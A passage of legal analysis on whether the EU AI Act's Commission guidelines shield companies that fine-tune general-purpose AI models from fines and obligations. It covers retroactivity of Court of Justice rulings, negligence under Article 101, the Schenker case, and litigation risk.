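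### How far the guidelines protect a company

The Court of Justice's interpretations normally apply from the date a rule took effect, not from the date of the judgment. If the Court eventually decides that a modification using 10% of the original compute makes a company a provider, the company that used 19% would have been a provider since it released its model, without having met any of a provider's duties.

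A company that followed the Commission's published criterion and kept evidence that it did would probably escape a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently", and it would be hard to call such a company negligent. EU courts also generally expect the Commission to follow its published policies unless it has a good reason not to.

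But this is only probable. In *Schenker*, a competition case from 2013, the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape a fine just because it relied on a law firm's advice or a national authority's decision. To claim a legitimate expectation, it needs precise assurances from the responsible authority. A fine-tuner is in a better position than Schenker, since the Commission is the responsible authority here and wrote the guidelines. Still, an "indicative" criterion that always requires a case-by-case assessment isn't a very precise assurance. A written answer from the AI Office on the company's own figures would be better.

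The guidelines also protect some positions much better than others:

| The company's position | Protection from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| It isn't a provider, because it used 19% of the compute and tests found no significant change | Strong |
| It isn't a provider, although it deliberately removed the model's refusals | Weak, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough |
| It is a provider, but has to test only the risks it changed | Almost none, because the guidelines don't limit Article 55 in this way |

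Even the strongest legal position helps a company only against fines. After the judgment, the company would have to do the evaluations, documentation and risk management it had left out, and the AI Office could order it to reduce risks or withdraw the model without having to prove negligence. The guidelines don't bind national courts either, so a customer could still sue if the company had promised that the model complied with the Act and it didn't.

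The question could reach the Court if a company challenges a Commission decision or if a national court asks for an interpretation in a private dispute. Challenging a fine is risky because the Court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it. If the Court interprets the Act more leniently than the Commission does, a company that paid a fine could get it cancelled, but a company that ran unnecessary tests probably couldn't recover what it spent on them.
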